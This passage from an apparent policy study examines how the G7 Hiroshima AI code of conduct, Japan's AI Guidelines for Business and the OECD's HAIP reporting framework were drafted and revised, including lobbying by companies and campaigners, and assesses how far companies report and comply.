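G7 drafters therefore almost certainly worked from the White House list. Evidence outside the two texts also fits this account. Blinken and Raimondo had announced the plan, and Deutsch and Nardelli reported that the Americans were carrying it out. Inflection AI, which had signed the White House commitments, describes the code in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* as building on "existing commitments, like those made at the White House".

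The matching phrases do not show that companies wrote the code. The White House published no drafts of the July list, so outsiders cannot tell which sentences came from the companies and which from officials. The American government, rather than the companies, took the list to the G7, and a voluntary code was on the agenda before the list existed. Not everything in the code came from Washington, since its request for traceability "in relation to datasets, processes, and decisions" follows the OECD's 2019 AI principles almost word for word. The matching phrases also do not show that the practices work.

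### Changes after the public draft

The G7's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* went out for comment in October. The Software & Information Industry Association, an American trade body, sent its comments to the US government on 24 October, six days before the final text, and wanted the G7 to stay close to the White House commitments (SIIA, 2023).

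| Subject | October draft | Final code | SIIA's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | "advanced AI systems" | "the most advanced AI systems" | Only models beyond the current frontier |
| Training data | "controls and audits" | "measures and protections" | A reminder to obey existing copyright law |
| Watermarking | No condition | "where technically feasible" | Recognition that research must continue |
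| User information in watermark data | Companies should leave it out | Companies may leave it out | The White House wording |
| Criminal misuse | Systems should not "enable" it | Systems should not "promote" it | Recognition that developers cannot prevent every misuse |
| Testing by outsiders | Included | Included | Not the default for every system |

On the first five subjects the G7 moved towards SIIA's position, though it seldom used SIIA's wording. The change on training data matters most. In the draft, companies "should commit" to safeguards for personal data and copyright material, and should support transparency about their training datasets. In the final code they "are encouraged" to adopt safeguards, and transparency is one measure they could choose. SIIA agreed that developers should protect personal data and copyright material, but the G7 did not accept its request to replace the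 passage on training data with a statement about complying with existing copyright law. Nor did the G7 add the explicit reference to NIST's risk management framework that SIIA wanted.

Unlike METI's 2021 guidelines, the code has a stricter earlier draft on record. If that draft represents the public interest, the changes meet the second condition in Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, a shift in policy towards the industry. The third condition, that the industry's actions caused the shift, is unproven, because the American delegation wanted the White House wording anyway and one letter written six days before publication may have had no effect.

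Campaigners had less success. In *ICCL submission on G7 generative AI consultation*, written for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, Shrishak (2023) asked the G7 to make developers withdraw systems whose risks they could not reduce and report near misses as well as serious incidents. Neither request appears in the code. He also asked the G7 to turn the preamble's ban on harmful systems into a numbered principle. The G7 kept the ban in the preamble and removed its explicit reference to systems that "violate human rights", though systems that pose substantial risks to human rights are still unacceptable under the code.

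In *Response to EC Consultation on Draft G7 Guiding Principles*, Davies asked on behalf of Connected by Data, a British campaign group, for a new principle giving affected communities a part in governing AI systems. The final code has a much narrower provision, that organisations should work with civil society and community groups to choose problems for AI to address. The process fell short of Ayres and Braithwaite's standard of tripartism because outsiders could comment on the rules but had no established role in writing or supervising them.

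### The case for the code

Supporters valued speed, and the G7 went from summit to code in a little over five months. Courthouse News reported in May 2023 that Vestager had argued for a voluntary code because the EU's own rules would take up to three years to apply. When the code came out, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen urged developers to sign it as soon as possible.

The other main argument is that the code gives countries common ground. *Shaping Global AI Governance*, a 2024 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, presents it as a bridge between countries with binding AI laws and countries without them. A company that sells in all seven countries would otherwise face a patchwork of requirements. One of the report's two authors, Hiroki Habuka, formerly worked on AI governance as a METI official. He and his co-author expect governments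 to refer to the code in new laws, companies to write it into contracts, and courts to consult it when they decide who is liable for harm.

Japan has built the G7 code into its AI Guidelines for Business. The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which Japan launched in May 2024 for countries that support the process, grew from 49 members to 66 by March 2026, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page kept by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American advocacy group. Joining imposes no legal duties on a country or its companies, so membership is better evidence of goodwill than of practice.

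The CSIS report counts the code's use in court as a strength, but that use could also produce legal endogeneity. A judge who treats following the code as evidence that a developer was careful would be applying a standard based largely on what a few American companies were doing in 2023.

### The case against

The CSIS report concedes that the code is too vague to be useful guidance. The White House commitments at least set a crude threshold, covering models more powerful than those they listed by name. The G7 replaced this with "the most advanced AI systems" and did not define the term, so each developer decides whether the code applies to it. One defence is that a threshold based on GPT-4 would have aged quickly, and the report suggests that the G7 left the term open to allow for technical change.

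The code also sets no level of risk at which a developer must stop. If a company's tests show that its new model gives useful help to someone making a biological weapon, the company should take "appropriate" steps to reduce the risk under action 1. The preamble adds that nobody should deploy systems that pose "substantial risks" to safety, but the company decides what counts as appropriate or substantial.

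Others objected that nobody checks compliance. Shrishak pointed out that people harmed by an AI system could not use the principles to complain to a regulator or go to court. He wanted national and international monitoring bodies that would publish regular reports. In 2025 the Center for AI and Digital Policy welcomed the first company reports under the code, but urged G7 leaders to turn the code's principles into enforceable law. Axios (2026) reported in September that the Trump administration had a voluntary framework for reviewing some advanced models before release, possibly with government access for up to 30 days, and that the EU was still discussing such testing with its G7 partners.

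Peter Schildkraut and Paula Millar, lawyers who advise companies on compliance, also question the common ground in *The Illusion of International Consensus* (2024). The disagreement over oversight supports them, because members could agree on the text only after postponing that question.

Davies made the sharpest criticism of the companies' influence. He criticized action 9, on using AI for the world's greatest challenges, which comes from the eighth White House commitment. He feared that it would let AI firms "capture and control supply-chains" for work on problems such as health and climate. He also warned of "ethical offsets", in which a company uses a good project in one place to excuse harm in another. He proposed giving AI resources and skills to the researchers and institutions already working on these problems. The G7 kept the action, although companies would want to do most of what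 it covers anyway. Davies's criticism fits some parts of the code less well. For example, action 11 covers copyright and personal data, on which developers had promised very little, though the G7 also weakened its own draft most there.

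## Japan's AI Guidelines for Business

By 2023, Japan had three official documents advising companies on AI: MIC's draft guidelines on AI research and development, its 2019 guidelines on using AI, and METI's governance guidelines. All three predated ChatGPT. In May 2023 the AI Strategy Council, a panel of experts that advises the government, said that the spread of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) might require revisions. METI and MIC then began combining the three documents into one that would be easier to follow. They published a draft in December, took public comments from 20 January to 19 February 2024, and issued version 1.0 of the AI Guidelines for Business on 19 April.

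The ministries describe the sources of the guidelines in their *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2"* (MIC and METI, 2026). MIC's two documents supplied material for the principles, and METI's supplied the structure for company governance. The ministries took the basic values from the 2019 Social Principles and rearranged them to fit the OECD's AI principles. They added the results of the Hiroshima Process, which the G7 was still negotiating while the ministries drafted the guidelines.

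### Who drafted them

Each ministry had its own panel, with a working group under it. Toshiya Watanabe of the University of Tokyo chaired METI's panel on the earlier governance guidelines and then its review committee for the new ones. The table shows the number of seats on METI's side, based on the member lists of the first committee and its working group, and on METI's list for the committee's ninth meeting (2026).

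| Members' background | Committee for version 1.0 | Working group for version 1.0 | Committee in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Law, audit and consulting firms | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Universities and public research institutes | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Consumer groups | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Industry or practitioner associations | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 11 | 16 |

Companies never held a majority on the committee. Most members of the working group were lawyers, seven from law firms and one employed by ABEJA. Its only academic was Hiroki Habuka, the former METI official who later co-wrote the CSIS report on the G7 code. Three members of the working group also sat on the committee, and Boston Consulting Group helped METI run the secretariat. Lawyers and consultants do not represent companies in these roles, but companies are the clients who will pay them for advice on the guidelines.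 As in 2021, consumer groups had seats on the committee but none in the working group.

Large technology companies are more visible on MIC's side. MIC's member list for its AI governance panel (2025) includes people from Fujitsu, SoftBank, Rakuten, KDDI, Google, Facebook Japan and Amazon Web Services, alongside academics, lawyers, a housewives' federation and a group concerned with technology for older people. The list dates from November 2025, so it shows who was advising MIC before the latest revision, not who advised it on version 1.0.

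The ministries say they also held discussions with companies and sought the opinions of about 100 experts from companies, research and civil society. They do not say how many experts came from each group. In the 2024 consultation, several organisations, mainly from industry, asked for details of this "multi-stakeholder" drafting, and the ministries replied that they would bear the comment in mind for future revisions.

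### From draft to final text

The ministries' published replies to the consultation cover 441 comments from 47 organisations and 3,506 from individuals. The organisations were mostly companies, trade associations and copyright holders, and one was an association of consumer counsellors. The ministries categorised comments calling for rules on copyright and illegal training data separately from comments on the text of the guidelines.

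The replies on the text set out what people asked for and what the ministries decided. They are unusually useful evidence because they name the organisations, though they group similar requests together and it is not always clear who made which request.

| Subject | Who asked | What the ministries agreed to change |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholders' expectations | JEITA, Keidanren | Firms "should" obey local law, but meeting stakeholders' requests is only "expected" |
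| Telling people that AI output influenced a business decision | Google, JEITA, Keidanren | Firms provide information "to a reasonable extent" in place of a plain duty to inform |
| What to disclose about an AI system | JEITA, Keidanren | The listed items are examples |
| Using AI to improve society | JEITA, the AI Governance Association and others | An aim to keep in mind, no longer a "responsibility" |
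| Bias in AI models | Google, Asia Internet Coalition | Developers should train on representative data and check systems for unfair bias |
| Keeping records | Recording Industry Association of Japan, Asia Internet Coalition | Firms should choose how long to keep logs with accident investigations and damages claims in mind |
| Disclosing that AI is in use | An individual | Firms should also disclose how far they use it |
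| Describing an AI service | An individual | Firms should explain its risks as well as its advantages |

JEITA and Keidanren had the clearest success. They argued that obeying the law differs from meeting stakeholders' expectations, and that a firm should be free to judge those expectations for itself. They offered a replacement sentence, which the ministries adopted with one connecting word removed. The request, the wording and the decision are all on record, which comes close to satisfying the second and third conditions of Carpenter and Moss's test, whereas nobody can show that a trade association's letter changed the G7 code. The public lost little from the replacement, because the original sentence had no legal force either.

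Some of the companies' other requests improved the text. Google and the Asia Internet Coalition, a lobby group for internet companies, complained that the draft's sentence on bias did not make clear what developers should do, and the final version does. SAS Institute, a software company, and an individual asked about resellers. The January 2024 draft of the appendix (MIC and METI) gives the example of a manufacturer that provides software to control smart home appliances. The final appendix (MIC and METI, 2024) adds a note to this example that a reseller may be the provider and would then owe customers an explanation.

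The ministries rejected several of industry's larger requests. The Asia Internet Coalition, Microsoft Japan, the software company Workday and BSA, a lobby group for software companies, wanted them to remove the suggestion that outside auditors might check a company's arrangements. They argued that there were no agreed technical standards for AI audits or professional standards for auditors yet, and several preferred that companies carry out impact assessments themselves. The ministries made no change and said they would consider the point in later revisions. They gave the same reply to requests to limit "advanced AI systems" to the most capable models. They also kept the advice to consider human involvement in decisions, although JEITA, Keidanren and Microsoft feared readers would think it was always required.

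Microsoft also proposed that developers following the G7 code, a voluntary text built largely on American company practice, be presumed to meet the matching parts of the guidelines. The ministries did not adopt the proposal.

The ministries also did not adopt the larger requests from critics of the industry. An association representing animation and film workers wanted firms to try to preserve jobs, and the ministries pointed to the passage on retraining. Universal Music and the Recording Industry Association wanted developers to log the individual works they used in training. The final text has more detail on logs but does not include this request. A law firm, Resonate, suggested that companies might have to publish the results of regular checks for bias, and the ministries answered that the draft already dealt with bias.

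### Three kinds of firm and ten principles

The main part of the guidelines covers why and what: the values that AI should serve and what firms should do about them. A much longer appendix covers how. The ministries divide firms into three kinds:

- An AI developer builds AI models or systems.
- An AI provider puts a model into a product or service and supplies it to others.
- An AI business user uses an AI system or service in its own work.

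One example in the appendix is an unstaffed convenience store, where cameras recognise what customers take and software charges them as they leave. The company that wrote the software is the developer, the chain's head office is the provider and the individual shops are the business users. The shoppers are "non-business users", whom the guidelines do not address. Some commenters objected that these are the people most likely to be harmed, and the ministries added a sentence explaining that the guidelines do cover what businesses should do for them. The guidelines also exclude firms and people who only supply data, leaving responsibility for the data with whoever obtains it.

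Ten principles apply to all three kinds of firm. Each firm should carry out seven of them itself: putting people at the centre, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency and accountability. Firms should pursue the other three (education, fair competition and innovation) together with the rest of society. Google and the Asia Internet Coalition argued that competition and education were the government's job and did not belong in advice to companies, but the ministries kept them in.

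The appendix lists extra duties for each kind of firm. On fairness, for example, a developer should look for bias in its training data and algorithms, a provider in the way it assembles the system, and a business user in the data and instructions it enters. Where the table has a dash instead of an extra duty, the general principle still applies.

The ministries kept METI's 2021 cycle for a firm's internal organisation under the name "behavioral goals", each with practice notes and invented examples. The columns on real organisations follow, and most cover the companies described earlier. A checklist summarises the main part, and a worksheet helps firms work out specific measures. According to the *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.2"* (MIC and METI, 2026), the checklist, worksheet, cases and comparison with foreign guidelines exist only in Japanese. This makes them harder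 for foreign suppliers to follow.

Firms may adapt the checklist and worksheet to their business and drop worksheet items they do not need. In the English appendix to version 1.1 (MIC and METI, 2025), the ministries say that nobody has to implement everything in it. They want firms to put most effort where the risk is greatest. In the 2024 consultation, JEITA and others worried that companies would complete the checklist and think they had finished.

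### Where the G7 code fits

The main part of the guidelines reproduces the eleven G7 Hiroshima principles for developers of advanced AI, along with the twelfth, on responsible use, which applies to everyone. The section for developers refers those who build the most advanced systems to the Hiroshima code of conduct, and the appendix explains the code in detail. The checklist has a separate page for the G7 principles.

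The G7 had called on organisations to commit to the code, but in the Japanese draft, firms "should comply" with it. The AI Governance Association, whose members are companies, and Mitsubishi Electric were among those who pointed out the difference and suggested a softer verb, because "comply" sounds like a legal duty. The ministries refused, saying they were quoting the Japanese translation of the G7 texts. The Japanese wording is therefore firmer than the English, though neither version is enforceable.

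The scope may also be widening. Through version 1.1, this part's heading limited it to businesses dealing with advanced AI. The 2026 outline calls on businesses involved in "all AI systems" to follow the G7 principles, though another page of the outline still lists the principles under advanced systems. The principles apply only where "relevant and appropriate", so a firm that uses ordinary sales-forecasting AI would have little to do.

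### One expectation, from principle to checklist

The appendix describes a company that uses AI to help it choose recruits. Its development department trains a model on past applications and the decisions made on them. Its system and human resources departments provide the tool, and recruiters across the group consult the output when they screen new applications. The group is therefore developer, provider and business user at once. A rejected applicant might want to know what part the software played.

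1. **The principle.** Under transparency, the group should give stakeholders information "to the reasonable extent necessary and technically possible". The examples include the fact that it uses AI, how far it uses it, how it collected the data, and what the system can and cannot do.
2. **The duties of each role.** The developers should explain the system's foreseeable risks and the remedies for them. The providers should explain proper and improper uses. The recruiters should tell applicants that the software's output informs the decision, have a person make a reasonable judgement, and set up a contact point for questions.
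3. **The behavioural goals.** The group should be able to explain how each AI system operates, and should consider publishing information about its AI governance.
4. **The checklist.** Somebody confirms that the group has dealt with transparency, using a list that the group may have adapted.
5. **The worksheet.** The group picks its measures, names a person responsible and sets a date for reviewing them.

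A careful employer could publish its test results for men and women, tell each applicant what the software had scored, and let rejected applicants ask for a second look. A less careful one might state on its careers page that it may use AI in screening, open a mailbox for questions, and have a recruiter briefly check the ranking before sending out rejections. It could withhold its error rates as a trade secret, because the ministries tell firms to respect trade secrets when disclosing information. If it filled in the worksheet and scheduled its next review for a year later, it could still truthfully say that it follows the guidelines.

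A company that hid its use of AI from applicants, or let the software reject them without human judgement, would still find it hard to make the same claim. But no official reads the worksheet, and the applicant has no right to see it.

The guidelines are just as flexible about outside evaluation. One behavioural goal is to verify that the company's AI management works, and the draft allowed either internal staff or external auditors to do this, so the group's own audit department would be enough. The goal for opinions from outside the company is only to "consider" them.

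Some industry comments, which the ministries grouped under BSA and the AI Governance Association, proposed that the guidelines identify high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets a job, a home or a loan. Companies using AI for these purposes would carry out an impact assessment and announce that they had done so. The recruitment tool would clearly have counted as high-risk. The ministries said they would consider the proposal later. Elsewhere in their replies, they explained that they had not set risk levels because these depend on the model and the service.

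### The revisions

The ministries call the guidelines a "living document". They made a minor update in November 2024 and a substantial one, version 1.1, in March 2025. In their summary of the changes (2025), MIC and METI trace most of them to one of the two panels or to companies they surveyed and interviewed.

MIC's panel wanted a fuller account of risk. Version 1.1 divides risks into technical risks, such as wrong answers, and social risks, including excessive dependence on AI, job losses and the concentration of data and profits. In the English appendix, the section on benefits and risks grew from six pages to twelve. The guidelines now list job losses, which the film and animation workers had raised a year earlier, as a risk, but they give no one a duty to address them.

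METI's panel asked for advice on contracts. Both panels wanted more on generative AI, including systems that search a company's own documents before answering and tools that write code. AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision, were mentioned for the first time. Panel members said that even large companies had only just started using generative AI and found it hard to know what governance it needed. They also said there were too few examples for small firms. The ministries responded with columns on NTT Data, the health start-up Ubie and the city of Kobe. Companies asked for help with matching effort to risk and with a shortage of qualified staff.

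Version 1.2 followed on 31 March 2026. It extends the text on AI agents and adds "physical AI", meaning AI that controls machines such as robots. The appendix outline's examples of benefits include agents that post to social media and analyse the response, robots that serve customers in shops, and drones that make deliveries. The outline's list of risks has no heading specific to agents, although existing headings such as accidents and misuse would cover some of the dangers.

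The outlines do not record who asked for the 2026 changes. The two new company columns are on IBM and Amazon Web Services. IBM's Japanese subsidiary has had a seat on METI's committee since version 1.0, and Amazon Web Services was on MIC's panel by November 2025. Both companies would have been obvious choices without a seat, but the official examples of good practice increasingly come from firms that also advise on the rules.

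According to METI's slides from July 2025, the ministries expect to update the guidelines once or twice a year but have not fixed or announced a frequency, so companies have no set timetable to plan around. During the 2024 consultation, JEITA and others asked how revisions would work, and one request was for a written minimum frequency.

### The AI Governance Association

Industry bodies do much of the work of putting the guidelines into practice. The AI Governance Association commented on the 2024 draft in more detail than most, and many of its requests were for help with applying it. It wanted examples of fair treatment, a definition of "AI literacy" so that firms would know how much training to give, and a clearer account of who should share what information with whom, from developer to user. It also suggested advice for third parties that evaluate AI systems, and research into which testing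 methods work.

The ministries put off most of these requests, but by November 2025 the association's executive director, Hiroaki Sakuma, was a member of MIC's panel. Version 1.1 also advises short-staffed companies to use cases and best practices collected through AI associations in their training. This resembles JEITA's role as a channel between ministries and companies, and it means that companies learn what the official text requires partly from other companies.

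### How many firms use them, and why they might

When METI consulted on its 2021 guidelines, one respondent asked what a company would gain by following a text with no legal force, or lose by ignoring it, and warned that without such incentives nobody might read it. In its published reply (2022), METI said that managing AI's risks while making the most of its benefits was important in itself. The question is still fair, since the ministries' summaries of versions 1.1 and 1.2 give no figure for how many companies, large or small, know of the guidelines or use them. The available evidence is indirect. The companies and panel members who asked for help in 2024 and 2025 had evidently tried to apply the text, and their complaints suggest that small firms found it hardest.

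Attitudes are better documented than practice. Ogawa (2024), in a working paper for the University of Tokyo, interviewed companies and studied citizens through group interviews and a survey. Both groups broadly accepted that rules should be stricter where risks are higher. The ministries state the same approach, but the guidelines do not specify where the line between high and low risk falls.

One of the 2024 comments, in a group that included JEITA, Google and the Japan Deep Learning Association, argued that Japanese companies tend to treat official guidelines as obligations, while foreign companies tend to see no duty to follow them. The comment was making a case for lighter rules, but its claim fits the history of administrative guidance, when ignoring a ministry could hurt a company. If the claim is right, the guidelines constrain domestic firms more than the foreign developers whose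 models many of them use.

Some of the contents are also binding because existing law already requires them. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business lobby led by Hiroshi Mikitani of Rakuten, pointed out in February 2024 that the draft mixed these legal requirements with voluntary advice. For example, a firm that mishandles personal data breaks the privacy law, even though the guidelines themselves are voluntary.

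Contracts can make other parts of the AI Guidelines for Business enforceable. A bank could require its software supplier to follow the guidelines, and a failure would then be a breach of contract. Because the guidelines specify so little, the bank would do better to name the tests it wants and the results it expects. METI published a checklist for AI contracts in February 2025, and version 1.1 of the guidelines refers readers to it. The panel on AI contracts had six members, four of them from law firms, and JEITA and Keidanren were observers. The ministries note that there is no clear standard for who is responsible when an AI system causes an accident, and that some companies hesitate to adopt AI as a result. They advise the parties to share the risk by agreement and to consider insurance.

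The government also buys AI. A Digital Agency team writing rules on how ministries buy and use AI observed the contract panel's work, and in May 2025 the agency issued guidelines on generative AI with check sheets for purchases and contracts. A ministry can use these sheets to make an expectation a condition of sale for companies that want government business.

Version 1.1 of the guidelines has a new footnote warning that management may be held responsible for supervising AI governance. Japanese company law already requires directors to take due care. In the Daiwa Bank case of 2000, which followed a trader's hidden losses in New York, the Osaka District Court held that this duty includes setting up a system to control business risks. If an AI system caused a large loss, shareholders could cite the guidelines as a description of what a careful board would have done. Directors could also present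 a completed checklist in their defence, and the court would have to decide whether to examine the practices it describes.

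## The OECD reporting framework for the G7 code

G7 leaders published their code of conduct in October 2023 without deciding who would check that companies followed it. In March 2024, G7 ministers meeting in Trento asked the OECD to develop ways of monitoring how organisations applied the code. The OECD produced a questionnaire in which organisations describe their own practices, and it publishes their answers.

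### Who wrote the questions

*Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) lists 17 organisations that helped the OECD with the questionnaire for the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP). Fourteen are companies or divisions of companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, NEC and OpenAI. The other three are DFKI, a German research centre; LNE, a French testing laboratory; and SaferAI, a French non-profit that studies how companies manage AI risks. The list includes no consumer groups or trade unions.

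According to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), 20 organisations from 10 countries tested a draft of the framework between July and September 2024. They included developers, start-ups, universities and firms that sell AI auditing and compliance services. Half of the countries were outside the G7, and two G7 members, France and Italy, had no participants. The OECD then planned to remove overlaps with other reporting schemes, shorten the text, build an online form and create a brand for organisations that took part.

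In the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, the 39 questions fall into seven sections:

1. Identifying and evaluating risks
2. Managing risks and securing information
3. Public reporting on AI systems
4. Company governance and incidents
5. Labelling AI content
6. Safety research
7. Benefits to society

Under each heading, the OECD lists the numbers of the matching actions in the code. Some questions use phrases that are older than the code, such as "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" and "insider threat detection program", which come from the White House commitments of July 2023. So in 2025 the OECD was partly asking American developers whether they were doing what they had promised two years earlier. Other questions, such as those on copyright and the sources of training data, go beyond those promises.

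Consulting companies made sense because they know what they can measure and disclose, but they also had an interest in questions that every company could answer without embarrassment. None of the 39 questions asks for a test score or an example of a product the company delayed because it was too risky.

### The launch and the disclaimer

The OECD launched the framework on 7 February 2025. Thirteen companies had already promised to report, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. Seven were Japanese (Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank) and six were American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce). The OECD (2025) set 15 April as the date for the first reports and accepted later ones on a rolling basis. All 13 companies reported, although Amazon's report did not appear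 until 31 October.

The G7 addressed its code to developers of "the most advanced AI systems". The OECD's reporting framework is open to almost any organisation that works with AI, because its definition of an advanced system covers any machine that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content or decisions. An organisation must also come from an OECD country, a member of the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental forum) or a country that has endorsed the OECD's AI principles.

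The OECD says on its website that it does not review, screen, verify or redact reports before publishing them. Each organisation confirms that its own answers are accurate. Recognition under the scheme's brand is neither an endorsement nor a certification that an organisation complies with the code. A customer who sees the brand without reading the disclaimer could easily assume that it is one or the other.

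### Who reported in the first round

Nineteen organisations had reported under the framework by the end of April 2025, and 25 had by the end of the year. Japan had nine of the 25 and the United States had seven. Canada and Germany had two each, and South Korea, India, Israel, Romania and Denmark had one each. Three G7 members, Britain, France and Italy, had none.

The most thorough outside assessment of this round is *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. They examined the 24 reports published by late November 2025, surveyed 110 people and held interviews. Of the 24 organisations that reported, 18 had at least 250 employees and three had fewer than ten. The organisations included developers of frontier models, telecommunications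 companies, IT service firms, consultancies and a South Korean preparatory school.

Some large developers did not report, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, even though Meta and Mistral AI had helped to shape the questions. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the design task force had submitted a report.

### What the OECD found in the reports

In September 2025 the OECD published its own analysis. Perset and Fialho Esposito, in *How are AI developers managing risks?*, examined the 20 reports available at that time. The main findings, as summarised in the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, were:

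- Larger technology companies described more advanced testing and paid more attention to risks to society as a whole.
- Developers of highly capable models had set thresholds for dangerous abilities. When a model crosses a threshold, the company adds safeguards.
- Companies that sell to the public tend to publish documents about their models. Those that sell to other businesses mostly disclose information in contracts, which outsiders rarely see.
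- Most organisations told users when AI was involved, but few used watermarks or similar technical markers. Larger firms were still piloting them.
- Organisations worked with governments and universities more than with civil society.

The OECD called these insights preliminary, but its press release opened with the more confident claim that leading developers "are taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure". The analysis cannot support that claim, because the OECD had only the companies' descriptions of their safeguards and did not test them. The 20 organisations had also volunteered, so they are probably not typical of the industry.

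It is also unclear how many of the reported practices are due to the G7 code. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, noted that companies emphasised EU legislation as an influence on their AI governance. The "Brussels effect" is the tendency of companies to follow EU rules outside Europe too. If this effect shaped the reported practices, the voluntary reports partly record the effects of a binding law.

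### Why the reports are hard to compare

The first reports varied in length and scope, although the OECD had said that companies could now offer "transparent, comparable information" about how they manage risk. They ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen of the 24 organisations described company-wide policies, ten combined these with information on particular models, and one concentrated on a model. Eight wrote mainly as AI developers and six mainly as deployers. Ema and colleagues interviewed staff from 11 participating companies, seven Japanese and four American, and many said that the purpose of some questions was unclear or that they did not know how much detail to give.

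Bogen and colleagues found that most answers were general and hard to verify. Companies described their red-teaming but rarely gave error rates or test scores. Most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. On privacy, companies tended to confirm that they had policies without explaining details such as how they removed personal information from training data. The researchers partly blamed the OECD's wording, since companies can easily answer a question that begins "Does your organization" with a reassuring yes.

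Some of the companies under the closest public scrutiny gave less detail than others, although they could have given the most. They referred readers to policies and system cards they had written for other purposes, so they kept control over what the public learned and in what form.

### One question, two answers

The reports that Anthropic and OpenAI published on 15 April 2025 show the problem. One question is about how the organisation tests whether a model is ready to move beyond development, with red-teaming as an example. The table gives each company's answer.

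| What a reader might look for | Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) | OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the tests | One sentence sending the reader to a section of Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a website it runs itself | Several paragraphs on red-teaming by people and by software |
| The scale of testing | None | More than 100 outside testers for one model, GPT-4o, speaking 45 languages |
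| Outside evaluators | None | The American and British AI safety institutes, and two independent groups, METR and Apollo |
| Test results | None | Links to system cards |
| A result that would stop a release | None | None |

A reader cannot compare the two companies' testing from these answers. Anthropic may have tested its models just as carefully, and its website may explain how. But Anthropic can change its website, so a report that relies on it is a poor record of what the company was doing in April 2025. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies answer inside the form, even if they copy the text from elsewhere.

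Part of OpenAI's answer is easier to check, because METR or Apollo could object if OpenAI misrepresented their work. Outsiders cannot easily confirm the number of testers, however, and OpenAI commits to reporting outside evaluators' findings only "where possible and relevant".

Neither answer gives the public much to hold the company to. The figure of 100 testers describes a past launch, and OpenAI could use ten for its next model without breaking any promise in that answer. OpenAI comes closer to a commitment in its answer on how it classifies risks, which says that a model rated "High" for dangerous capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" needs them before OpenAI develops it further. OpenAI rates the models itself and decides which safeguards are sufficient.

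The two companies gave the same answer to one question, writing "yes" when asked whether they use incident reports to help identify risks. This is the only yes-or-no question on the form, and the answers provide almost no information.

### Version 2.0

Participants had asked the OECD for a shorter form, separate tracks for different kinds of organisation, clearer guidance and regular updates. On 28 May 2026, during France's G7 presidency, the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of the framework after a pilot in seven countries. The new form is simpler and more structured. It distinguishes between organisations that develop models, those that build applications and those that use AI systems, so each can focus on the questions that suit its role. In the first round, TELUS Digital, a Canadian IT services company, had to mark several sections "not applicable". Organisations can now also refer to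 testing tools in an OECD catalogue, and the questions take account of AI agents.

The OECD designed the new version with small and medium-sized firms in mind, many of which lack the staff to complete a long questionnaire. Some specialised firms had also assumed that the scheme was meant for large model developers. Bogen and colleagues had also recommended separate guidance for different roles. Their other proposals included more figures in the answers and a statement of which parts an independent auditor had checked. The OECD mentioned neither of these in its announcement.

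Participation has grown since then, mainly in France.

| Organisations reporting | 2025 | 2026, to 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Other countries | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

Sixteen of the 35 participants had also reported in 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The newcomers included the Canadian model developer Cohere, the Paris transport operator RATP and the Japanese health start-up Ubie. Britain and Italy still had no participants.

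An organisation's pledge to report has become a less reliable sign that it will do so. At the launch of version 2.0, the OECD named 55 organisations that had promised to use the new form, but only about 20 of them had published a report by the end of November. Mistral AI was among those that had not. Amazon, SoftBank and Preferred Networks had reported in 2025 and promised to do so again, but had not yet published a second report.

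The OECD invites organisations to update their reports every year. Of the 35 reports from 2026, 31 are dated 2 October. Anthropic's first report referred readers to documents on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its second appeared more than 17 months later, after the company had released several newer models. A customer choosing a model in mid-2026 would have found little current information in the first report itself.

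The next OECD review will cover reports that arrived by 1 September 2026, and the OECD's website still lists it as a planned review. The review should show whether the structured form has produced more precise answers. It will be harder to tell whether companies' practices have improved, because the questions have changed as well.

### The Friends Group and its partners

The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, through which governments outside the G7 support the process, held its second meeting in person in Tokyo on 15 and 16 March 2026 and adopted an Action Plan for the year. A parallel Partners' Community of companies and organisations helps these governments put the process into practice and encourages AI developers to report. The Community had 16 founding members in February 2025 and 38 members by March 2026, according to CAIDP, which is a member. Other members include the World Bank,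 SaferAI, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Supporting the process does not always mean taking part in the reporting. Bogen and colleagues counted 13 countries in the Friends Group, including Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Vietnam, whose organisations could not report because their governments did not meet the OECD's conditions. Most developers in the Partners' Community had reported by January 2026, but two members, Adobe and IBM, had still not done so by the end of November.

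### What companies gain from reporting

Many of the staff Ema and colleagues interviewed said that preparing a report had benefits inside the company. To answer the questions, engineers, lawyers and managers had to agree on who was responsible for what. Several Japanese companies found this coordination difficult, which suggests that some departments had not discussed the subject much before. But the interviewees had written their companies' reports, so they had reason to think the work worthwhile.

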